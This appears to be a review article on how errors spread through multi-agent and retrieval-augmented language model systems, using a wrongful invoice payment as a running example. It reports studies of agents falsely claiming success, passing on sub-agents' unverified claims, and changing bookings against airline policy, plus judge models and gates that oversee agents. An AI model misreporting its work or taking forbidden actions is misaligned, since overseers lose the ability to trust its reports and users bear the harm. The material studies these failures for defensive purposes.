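# Behavioural modelling and risk propagation in multi-agent and retrieval-augmented language model systems

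## Language models between the user, the system and its actions

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People first used these models mainly to answer questions, but developers now build them into larger programs, where a model's output may go to a database, a bank or another model before anyone reads it. In a multi-agent system, several models divide a task and send messages to one another. In a retrieval-augmented system, a model answers from documents that the program has just looked up. Many products combine the two. In this field, behavioural modelling means describing what the models in such a system normally do, usually by learning from records of past runs, so that unusual behaviour can be detected. Risk propagation is the spread of a mistake from the document or model where it began to others that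 rely on it, and from there to some harm.

Suppose a clerk types "pay invoice 4417 if the full order of 50 units has arrived". The user intent is what the clerk wants done, including any conditions and limits, as far as this can be known from the request. The system state is the set of facts held in the databases, files and services the system works on, including how many units have arrived. The language models interpret both the intent and the state, and whether the invoice is paid depends on those interpretations.

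### Agents, tools and retrieval

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay an invoice by itself. As Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, it can do more only through tools, which the surrounding program runs on its behalf. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps. First, the program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. Second, the model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its parameters, such as "pay invoice" with the number 4417. Third, the program, which holds the passwords and the connection to the bank, executes the call. Fourth, it sends the result back to the model in a second request. Fifth, the model writes its answer or makes another tool call,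 which the program handles in the same way.

Some tools only look up information, such as the weather or a customer's account. Others alter the system state, for example by refunding a lost order, as in OpenAI's guide. A call that does this is a state-changing action. An invented action can do damage directly, whereas an invented sentence does none until somebody acts on it. *R-LAM* (2026) observes that when models run scientific workflows, an invented action can corrupt a dataset, often without anyone noticing straight away.

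An agent is a language model with a role, its own context and usually tools. The context is all the text in the model's input when it writes: standing instructions, the request, earlier messages and tool results. Writers disagree about what counts as an agent. Weber includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, while others require tools, planning or some control over the course of the work. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word for models that direct their own process, and calls a system a workflow if the developer has fixed its path in code. This distinction matters less for the spread of errors than it seems to, because errors cascade through workflows too, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

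Training on public text does not give a model the contents of one company's delivery notes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such information by fetching documents when a question is asked and placing them in the model's context. In the common form that Weber describes, a program splits the collection into short passages beforehand and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that puts passages with similar content close together. When a question comes in, the program converts it too and inserts the nearest passages into the prompt. The model takes no part in the search. Closeness is a poor guide to truth, since a delivery note that went out of date two weeks ago can be as close to the question as the current one. In agentic RAG, an agent uses search as a tool, so it chooses what to look for, reads the result and may search again.

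An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and delegates the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Very little text may pass between them. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a sub-agent by default receives a single string of text from its parent, without the parent's conversation, and returns only its final message, not the files and search results it gathered along the way. A developer can also let a sub-agent start with a copy of the whole conversation. Sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, so a condition like the clerk's "if" may have to be preserved through several rewordings. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a case from a real product in which the lead agent gave short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work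 on the supply chains of 2025.

### Chain, star and mesh

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system as $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$, where $A$ is a set of agents, $E$ is their shared environment, $C$ is a communication topology and $\Omega$ is an orchestration policy. The topology, or layout, determines which agents can send messages to which others. The policy determines, among other things, how the system combines the agents' results and when it stops. Three topologies are very common.

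In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) uses a chain for programming tasks that runs from design to code to review to test, with no coordinator and no way to return to an earlier stage. In a star, specialist agents take instructions from a central orchestrator and return results to it, but never message each other. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other by naming it from a list of peers in its instructions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, also calls these layouts waterfall, hub and spoke, and swarm, respectively. Ten agents have nine links between them in a chain, or in a star if one of them is the orchestrator. In a full mesh they have 45, or $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ agents. According to Weber, centrally controlled designs dominated practice in 2025.

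The clerk's request could go through any of these. In a star, the orchestrator would ask one agent for the delivery notes, send them to a second for a summary and then instruct a third to pay, so every fact passes through the orchestrator's context. In a mesh, but not in a chain, the paying agent could write back to ask for the date of a note.

A layout determines only which agents can write to which others. The trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, shows what happened in a particular run. It can be drawn as an execution graph, in which each node is an agent's output and each arrow runs from one output to another that it helped produce. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "sender" and "receiver" for the two ends of an arrow. The graph has no loops, even when two agents in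 a mesh exchange many messages, because an output can draw only on earlier outputs.

### One run to the wrong payment

The chain in this example has three agents. The program gives all three the clerk's sentence, and apart from that each receives only what the previous agent wrote. The first is a retriever, which here means an agent with a tool that searches the delivery notes, though elsewhere the word often means the search program alone. The second is an analyst, which has no tools and summarises what it receives. The third is a payer, which can call the bank.

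The supplier wrote a delivery note for 50 units, then held ten back and sent 40. Warehouse staff counted the boxes and entered 40 in the warehouse table. Nobody removed the old note.

The retriever searches for invoice 4417, finds the old note and accurately reports that it says 50 units. The analyst then writes that the full order of 50 units has arrived. This turns a statement about the note into a statement about the warehouse, and the summary omits the note's date, which might have raised a doubt. The payer checks the summary against the clerk's condition, finds that the summary satisfies it, and writes a tool call to pay the invoice. The program executes the call and the bank confirms the payment. The payer tells the clerk that the order came in complete and that the invoice is paid, although none of the three agents has opened the warehouse table.

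A model in this position reads the user's intent from language, reads the system's state through tools and documents, and writes an action. The error in the run above was a misreading of the state, but a misreading of the intent could have led to the same payment even with correct figures. If an orchestrator had shortened the clerk's sentence to "pay invoice 4417" before passing it on, the payer would have had no condition to check, and a summary with the correct number, 40, would not have stopped the payment. Each misreading also becomes input to the next agent. Because the receiver acts on what it takes the sender to mean, messages between models are part of the execution path, as *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) puts it.

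There is a standard way to write this down. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG, treat the agent as a decision-maker that cannot see the true state $s_t$ at step $t$. It takes an action $a_t$, for instance a search, and gets back an observation $o_t$, which depends on both the state and the action. The observation goes into a working memory,

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\},$$

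and the model's policy $\pi(a \mid M)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. The survey has in mind the knowledge in a document collection, but a warehouse table fits the scheme just as well. The thing to notice is that $s$ does not appear in the policy. In the invoice run $s$ contains 40 and the payer's memory contains 50, and the choice to pay depends on the 50. The payer's only evidence about the delivery, moreover, is a message from the analyst.

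Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, and gives tool results as an example. This advice is sound but incomplete, because the old delivery note was also a tool result. Whether an agent gets ground truth here depends on which tool it consults and how directly that tool reflects the facts.

### Error, inconsistency and risk

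An error is a claim that does not match the system state or an action that does not match what the user wanted. An inconsistency is a disagreement between two things that should match, such as an intent and an action, an agent's belief and the system state, or a claim and its source.

Either can occur without the other being apparent. Anyone who sees both the note and the table can tell that they disagree without knowing which is right. Perhaps the staff miscounted, and there are 50 units on the shelf after all. The note, the summary and the payment agree, but all three rest on a false number, so a program that compared the agents' messages only with one another would flag nothing.

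Risk brings in the harm. Reid and colleagues follow the vocabulary of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. For them a failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail, and it becomes a risk when one considers its probability together with the severity of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, $R = p \times h$, which gives the expected harm. Say, with invented figures, that the analyst gets the count wrong in 2 runs out of 100 and that each wrong payment costs the company 1,000 euros. The risk is then 20 euros a run. If the analyst also misspells the supplier's name in 20 runs out of 100, and nobody is the worse for it, the more frequent error carries no risk at all. (Multiplying has a weakness: a rare loss that would bankrupt the company can come out equal to a frequent small one.)

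Much of the technical literature uses "risk" in a narrower sense. Ganguly and colleagues give each agent $v$ an error indicator $E_v$, equal to 1 if the agent's output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define the agent's error risk as $r_v = P(E_v = 1)$. This is only the probability of an error and does not include harm. Risk in the full sense also depends on what the agent is in a position to do. An error risk of 5% has different consequences in an agent that drafts memos than in the agent that makes payments.

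Two measures recur in studies that test a score or an alarm for errors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong output as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a detector flags as wrong at a given threshold.

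### Propagation and common cause

A receiving agent adopts a claim when it uses the claim as a premise for its own work. Quoting a claim to question it does not count. An error propagates when it passes from one component to another through adoption, and a component can be a document as well as an agent. In the invoice run, the retriever relays the figure in the note, the analyst adopts it, and the payer adopts the analyst's summary.

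A local error, by contrast, is one that an agent makes itself. Reid and colleagues describe an invented case from a factory's supply chain that contains both kinds of error. A forecasting agent makes a local error when it misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then inherits that error and orders materials for 105,000 units, though its own arithmetic may be flawless.

Agents can also make the same error without exchanging messages. Suppose a cautious developer adds a second analyst to the invoice system and lets the payer act only when both analysts agree. Both analysts report 50 because they read the same old note, so their errors have a common cause. A shared model can have the same effect if it tends to misread a certain kind of table. Reid and colleagues call correlated failures among agents built on similar models "monoculture collapse" and distinguish them from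 cascades.

If each analyst were wrong in one case out of ten, independently of the other, both would be wrong together in one case out of a hundred. If instead the note is out of date in one case out of ten and both analysts copy it faithfully, they are wrong together in one case out of ten. The second analyst then adds cost and a false sense of security without reducing the errors caused by the note.

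An error that one agent passes to another can look the same in a trace as an error that both make because of a common cause, since the same false number appears in two places. One way to tell them apart is to replace the first agent's wrong message with a correct one and run the rest again. The second agent's mistake should disappear if the error had propagated, but remain if the two mistakes had a common cause. Because model outputs are partly random, the comparison takes several reruns. Sometimes the system's layout is enough to rule out propagation between agents. In what *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* calls an independent system, agents report only to an aggregator, so one agent cannot have passed the error to another.

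A single failure can involve both a common cause and an inherited error. In the system with two analysts, the analysts' errors share a common cause, and the payer inherits the result. A query to the warehouse table would have revealed the missing ten units. Screening the messages between agents for contradictions would not have prevented the payment, because the messages contained none.

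## Actions that depart from the user's intent or the system's state

The wrong payment in the invoice run departed from both the clerk's intent and the system's state. The payer paid although the clerk's condition had failed, and it relied on a figure of 50 when the warehouse table held 40. Either mismatch can occur without the other, and a check that finds one can easily miss the other, so each needs its own definition.

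### Two definitions

Let $W(x)$ be the set of actions that the user would accept if the facts were $x$. For the clerk, the payment is in $W(50)$ but not in $W(40)$. As before, $s_t$ is the system state when the agent acts, and $a_t$ is the action. The agent's belief about the state is $b_t$, where "belief" means only a claim that the agent states or uses as a premise.

An action is inconsistent with the user's intent when $a_t \notin W(s_t)$. A belief is inconsistent with the state when $b_t \neq s_t$ in a way that matters to the task. Both inconsistencies occur in the invoice run. The payment is still in $W(b_t)$, because paying would have been right if 50 units had arrived. The payer understood the request but had the facts wrong. A payer that never received the clerk's condition could have the facts right and still pay.

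This distinction affects what a reviewer has to check. If $a_t \notin W(b_t)$, the reviewer can find the mistake from the clerk's original request and the agent's own context. If $a_t$ is in $W(b_t)$ but not in $W(s_t)$, the payment is wrong but fits everything in the agent's context, so a reviewer who reads only that context will approve it. Some errors fit neither definition. If the staff had miscounted and typed 50 into the table, the belief would match the recorded state and the payment would match the intent, but the company would still pay for ten missing units.

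An agent can also form a false belief after it acts, as when the bank rejects a payment and the payer tells the clerk that it went through. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs with labelled faults, calls this a "state false report" and judges it separately from the action. If an agent with read-only access tries to edit a title and then claims to have changed it, it commits two faults. An agent can also succeed and fail to report it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, and mostly kept navigating. A payer that does not register a completed payment might make it twice.

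### Hard cases

Some requests do not determine $W$. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one case the customer was to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one. An agent that picks the other card has not departed from any intent it could have known. It seems best to call an action inconsistent only if it fits no reasonable reading of the request. The agent should ask the user when reasonable readings call for different actions and the action is hard to undo.

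Users also change their minds, so $W$ has to follow the latest instruction. If the clerk writes "leave 4417 for now" while the analyst is working, a payment that matched the request at the start no longer does. Even if every agent in the chain received the clerk's original sentence, the new message may never reach the payer.

The state can also change after an agent reads it. Suppose the payer does open the warehouse table and finds 50 units, but a minute later a worker writes off ten as damaged. Every claim was true when the agent made it, but the belief is false at the moment of payment. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists such "stale reads" among the failures documented in deployments of vector databases. Reading again just before acting shortens the time in which the state can change but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate it, the database must perform the check and the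 change as a single operation, which is harder when the money moves through an outside bank.

An agent may also rightly refuse some instructions. $W$ describes what the user would accept, but the company running the agent also has rules, and a correct action must satisfy both. Cuadron and colleagues give the example of a passenger who wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. One agent changes it anyway and adds 100 dollars to the price. Another cancels the booking, which the passenger never wanted. An agent that explains the rule and leaves the booking alone disappoints the passenger but does nothing inconsistent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, by Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, proposes a training method for this choice, on the grounds that methods aimed at completing tasks break down when one misstep can cause irreversible harm.

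Finally, an agent can match the user's intent by luck. A payer that never checks the delivery still does what the clerk intended whenever all 50 units happen to have arrived. Such cases may be common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) summarises work by Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure, such as skipped policy checks, in 27–78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes.

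### How common the mismatches are

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 traces without a prepared list of failures. The researchers used these readings to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their final Cohen's kappa was 0.88. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators always agree.

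OpenAI's language model o1 labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and they had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

Mismatches between reasoning and action made up 13.2% of failure labels, second only to needless repetition of steps at 15.7%. These are shares of labels rather than of traces, since the 14 percentages add up to 100. A reasoning–action mismatch also differs from an inconsistency between intent and action. A payer that writes "only 40 units arrived, so the condition fails" and then pays would count as a mismatch, but the payer in the invoice run would not, because its reasoning and its payment agreed. Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) are closer to a departure from intent, and missing and faulty verification together account for another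 17.3%. None of these figures gives the rate of either inconsistency as defined above.

The models are also old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, CodeLlama and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released between 2023 and early 2025, so the overall failure rates of 41% to 86.7% are weak evidence about current systems. The shares also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still cites an earlier count, from about 200 traces, that put misalignment between agents at 36.94%. In the later version, the six modes in that group sum to about 32%.

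Later researchers have mostly reused the categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies them to systems that adapt their own layout, with newer models such as GPT-oss-20B. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends them to agents that keep their contexts private. Step repetition, the most frequent label in MAST, has no counterpart there because it presupposes a shared process. Disobeying the task specification becomes more serious when a task passes from one agent to another, since a condition such as the clerk's "if" can be lost in the handoff.

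### False reports of success

Advani compared what agents claimed with what the database contained in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents used eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming success, which is about 6% of all runs. In 753 others the agent admitted failure or handed over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

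The share was 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom the simulated customer can verify the state independently, which Advani suggests may suppress false claims, though it would take more such environments to establish the cause. According to Cuadron and colleagues, wrong reference answers in τ-bench's airline and retail tasks carried over into τ²-bench, while telecom was new, so some of the apparent false successes may be accurate reports of work that the benchmark incorrectly marked as failed.

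In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, the agents claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. For this figure, Advani included only runs with an explicit report, from agent designs that sometimes reported failure. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

Newer models still make false claims, at rates that vary widely. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that write code to control a robot arm and must judge from camera images and sensor data whether they have finished. One system, Astra, falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts and correctly reported failure in 70.0%. Two systems built on Anthropic's Opus models falsely claimed success in 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Some attempts ended without any claim because the agent ran out of budget, so an agent that made no false claim did not necessarily recognise that it had failed.

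A report can be false even when every detail in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". Every step had worked, but the agent had not fulfilled the request because it pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. Overstatements of success made up 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims in that study.

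*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions from actual use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes found. The rate per session could be far lower. The paper also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from sub-agents to users without verifying them, which means one agent can rely on another's false report.

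### Which steps need a check

Checking every step would be slow, and most steps only look things up. Cuadron and colleagues tested whether the steps that alter the state matter more. They took a successful run of each task as a reference and counted how far another run departed from it in the number of state-changing steps, $d_{\text{mut}}$, and in the number of other steps, $d_{\text{non}}$. They then fitted a logistic regression, which can be written as

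$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{\text{mut}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{non}}.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Each additional departure in a state-changing step therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, this factor was 0.04, compared with 0.81 for other steps. If the chance of success starts at 80%, one departure in a state-changing step lowers it to about 14%, while one in another kind of step lowers it to about 76%. Across three models and two domains, each departure in a state-changing step cut the odds by 55–96%, though state-changing steps made up only 14–18% of all steps.

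The size of this effect is partly due to the benchmark. τ-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an extra refund will usually fail the task, while an extra lookup cannot fail it directly. The measure also counts steps regardless of their contents, so a single payment to the wrong account has a distance of zero. The finding still helps in deciding where to put a check, because harm in real systems also comes mainly from changes to the state.

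### Reading the state again

The simplest way for an agent to check a payment is to query the warehouse table just before paying and ask the bank afterwards whether the money moved. Agents often skip checks after they act. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item on a shopping site. The experimenters had arranged for the network to send a forged confirmation, and the agent declared the task complete without opening the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents in the study ended 99–100% of the altered runs by declaring completion, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. The researchers deliberately made these tasks hard, so the rates do not apply to ordinary browsing.

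A second reading helps only if it comes from a better source than the old delivery note. Any system that retrieves documents faces the separate problem of deciding which of two conflicting records to trust.

### Records and gates

A condition such as the clerk's is easier to enforce if the system records it outside the conversation. An entry might contain the action (pay invoice 4417), the trigger (the warehouse count reaches 50) and the status (waiting). Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much influence such a record should have on the agent. Their record is a structure $G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$, where $V$ is the set of steps in the task, $E$ holds the prerequisites between them, $\sigma$ gives each step a status (to do, blocked, done or cancelled), and $\alpha$ contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly asked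 to repeat. A step becomes "done" only when the program has a receipt showing that it ran, which keeps the agent's false claims of completion out of the record.

In the experiment, a scripted user guides an agent through a procurement plan over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order, cancelling one midway and mentioning finished ones again. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out each due step once, repeats a step only when explicitly told to, and does nothing else. Zhang and colleagues compared four arrangements. In the first three, the agent saw the conversation alone, with an accurate checklist, or with a one-line instruction each turn, such as "already done". The fourth kept the instruction and added a gate that refused any action the record ruled out. The table gives the share of successful episodes on ten-step plans, with 128 episodes per figure. "Reasoning" means that the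 model works through each turn before replying.

| Arrangement | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction each turn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Accurate information alone helped the models without reasoning surprisingly little. In one episode the agent remarked that the checklist showed a step as done, then booked it again. An unverified status list that the agent wrote itself worked better than the accurate checklist, at 0.70 against 0.55 for Qwen3-235B without reasoning. The gate's advantage over instructions is less certain for that model, because the main scoring counts a booking code quoted in a refusal as a booking. Under a scoring rule that accounts for such quotations, the difference is no longer statistically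 reliable.

The gate also transferred to τ²-bench. After Zhang and colleagues compiled the airline's policy into it, Qwen3-235B's single-attempt success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.54, and the share of episodes with a wrongful database change fell from 54% to 35%. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

A gate can block correct actions when its record is wrong. In the larger model's runs with the gate, the agents left out 68 due steps, 35 of which the record wrongly listed as blocked. The gate also depends on a model call that matches each request to a step in the record. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword every request, the call still matched about 97.6% of them correctly, but success fell from 1.00 to 0.78. Over 44 turns, a 2.4% error rate means roughly one mismatched request per episode.

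The damage was greater on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from free text when to act on an earlier intention. With Qwen3.6-35B, a gate that enforced a model's judgement of what was due refused about 22 selections per run, 17 of which were in fact due. Success dropped to 0.55, compared with 0.63 with the conversation alone and 0.72 when the record was displayed but not enforced. A gate suits a condition like the clerk's, where a program can compare a count with 50, but not one like "pay if the delivery seems fine", which requires judgement.

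Refusals can also cause false reports. In the main experiment with the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused bookings appeared to the user as completed, because the agent received notice of the refusal only on the next turn. Notifying the agent in the same turn eliminated the problem.

### Asking the user

The safeguard in SABER leaves the decision to a person. A helper model examines each proposed tool call, and if the call would change the state, the helper restates it in ordinary language and asks the user to confirm. This interrupts about one turn in six. The helper also reminds the main model of the relevant rules before such a step and trims old material from its context. (The 2026 benchmark *SABER*, which judges coding agents by the final state of their workspace, is a different work.)

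Cuadron and colleagues corrected τ-bench's faulty tasks before measuring the effect. On the corrected airline tasks, success rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On retail tasks, it rose from 66.9% to 77.7% for Qwen3-Thinking but fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4, from 82.3% to 81.0%. In a separate comparison on airline tasks with Qwen3-Thinking, reminders and confirmations each added about ten points, and about twenty together. On retail tasks, either one alone did better than both combined.

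Claude Sonnet 4 played the user in these tests, as a customer with the task's instructions at hand. This simulated customer had a clear goal and was not subject to fatigue, whereas an office worker who approves thirty payments a day may stop reading the questions. Asking for confirmation is also much better at catching misread intent than a misread system state. If the payer had asked, "Shall I pay invoice 4417, since all 50 units have arrived?", the clerk would probably have agreed, because the clerk had set the condition without knowing the count. A useful question would include where the figure came from and how old it was.

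### A second model as judge

A developer can instead give the request and the proposed action to a second model and ask whether they match. Advani's results on false success are discouraging, though they concern runs that had already ended. On τ²-bench, none of five judge models exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any of five kinds of prompt, even with the complete task specification. The best result on AppWorld was 0.54, close to chance. The judges relied on confident closing language in τ²-bench and on long sequences of actions in AppWorld, and neither is good evidence that the state has changed.

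Simple statistical classifiers did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench using word patterns and 0.95 on AppWorld using only the sequence of tool calls. In AppWorld, agents with false successes tended to read the state without modifying it and then claim completion, which a program can detect without understanding the task. The classifiers were tested on new tasks from the same benchmark they were trained on, so a company would have to train classifiers on its own traces.

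A judge that intervenes during a run can also disrupt runs that would have succeeded. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied runtime enforcement on τ-bench and describe a trade-off between safety and task success that depends on task length. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* adds that the main benefit of testing such a system beforehand can be learning when not to intervene. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 runs would fail without a judge. The judge flags 16 of these, and interrupting them makes 4 succeed. It also flags 12 of the 80 good runs, and interrupting them makes 5 fail. The system then completes 79 tasks with the judge and 80 without it, even though the judge flagged most of the failures.

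## Conflicts among retrieved documents

A judge model, like the agent it checks, depends on the records in its context. In the invoice run, that context held only one delivery note, for 50 units. If the supplier had also issued a corrected note for 40 units and the search had returned both, the analyst would have had to choose one or report the disagreement.

Researchers call a contradiction between two retrieved documents an inter-context conflict. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts what the model learned in training, as when a retrieved leaflet gives a different maximum dose for a drug. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) takes both terms from a taxonomy by Xu and colleagues (2024), which also includes contradictions within the training knowledge. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), contradictions of this third kind appear as different answers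 to reworded versions of one question. A system that cites its sources can also give an answer that contradicts the document it cites. For example, the analyst might write that 40 units came but cite the note that records 50.

### Faithful and false

An answer is factual if it is true, and faithful if the evidence given to the model supports it. Neither property implies the other. In the table, the old note is the only evidence, and the supplier actually sent 40 units.

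| Answer | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| "The note lists 50 units" | Yes | Yes |
| "The supplier sent 50 units" | Yes | No |
| "The supplier sent 40 units" | No | Yes |
| "The supplier sent 45 units" | No | No |

A program that checks answers only against their sources would accept "the supplier sent 50 units" and reject the correct figure. If the context contains both notes, the faithful answer is that they disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt for this kind of answer. The prompt tells the model to attribute claims to particular documents, acknowledge conflicting views and make definite claims only where several documents support them.

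A citation doesn't prove that the model used the document. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this by altering values in the retrieved passages. An answer with the altered value presumably came from the passage, while one with the original value probably came from training, even if it cites the passage. In one case, the altered passages dated the last season of the television show Jersey Shore to 2029. Qwen2.5-14B answered 2029, cited the passages and remarked that the dates seemed unusually high. The study counts this as an answer from the passages because the model still asserted the date. A program that copied only the date into a database would lose the remark.

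### Documents against training

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. Each model answered first without a document and then with one, and the researchers had altered the correct value in many of the documents. GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of the cases where its own answer had been right, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus's lower error rate did not come from ignoring documents.

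Models adopted small errors more often than large ones. The reference answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for one use was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 without a document, switched to 45 when the document gave that value, and kept its own answer when the document gave 300. Models also adopted the document's value more often when they had assigned a low probability to their first answer. Adding four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to follow the wrong one, but their overall accuracy also fell.

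These models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a result by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions it could answer from training, but 33.7% when the context contained highly plausible contrary information. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models gave the document's answer in most cases on all but one dataset. GPT and Claude kept their trained answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models.

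The same study looked at whether models disclose the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted it much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so the user may never learn of the disagreement. Claude flagged conflicts more often in the justification than in its reasoning. The models were misled most on psychology questions, where they also flagged the fewest conflicts.

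A drop in a model's confidence is not a reliable sign that documents conflict. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute, even though developers add retrieval largely to keep changing facts current.

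This trained knowledge doesn't help with invoice 4417, because the order wasn't in the model's training data. Both 40 and 50 are ordinary quantities, so the model has to choose between them using only the documents.

### Which document wins

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and measured each paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer matched it. Making a paragraph more obviously relevant to the question raised its win rate, while adding scientific references or a confident tone made little difference or lowered it. The tests covered GPT-4 and several smaller models of that period. The researchers did not include web addresses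 or publication dates, so the study did not test whether the models would have used them.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did supply the source. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or event, and asked which value was right. If $C$ is the prompt with the bare tables and $C'$ is the same prompt with a source named for each, the source preference for answer $A$ is

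$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

Suppose a model gives answer $A$ a probability of 50% when neither answer has a source, and 62% when $A$ is attributed to a government agency and the other answer to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 12 percentage points. The facts were invented, so knowledge from training could not affect the choice. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

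This ranking reversed when two social media users gave the same answer in two separate tables. Every model then preferred their answer to the government's, and the preference shifted by 33.9 points on average. The shift was still 30.0 points when the second table was an exact copy from the same user, which added no evidence, but only 6.2 points when a single table carried both users' names. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it.

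Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility worked better, cutting the effect of repeating an unattributed claim by 79.2% while preserving 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source. The models also seldom declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues named no sources and offered the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 3%, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

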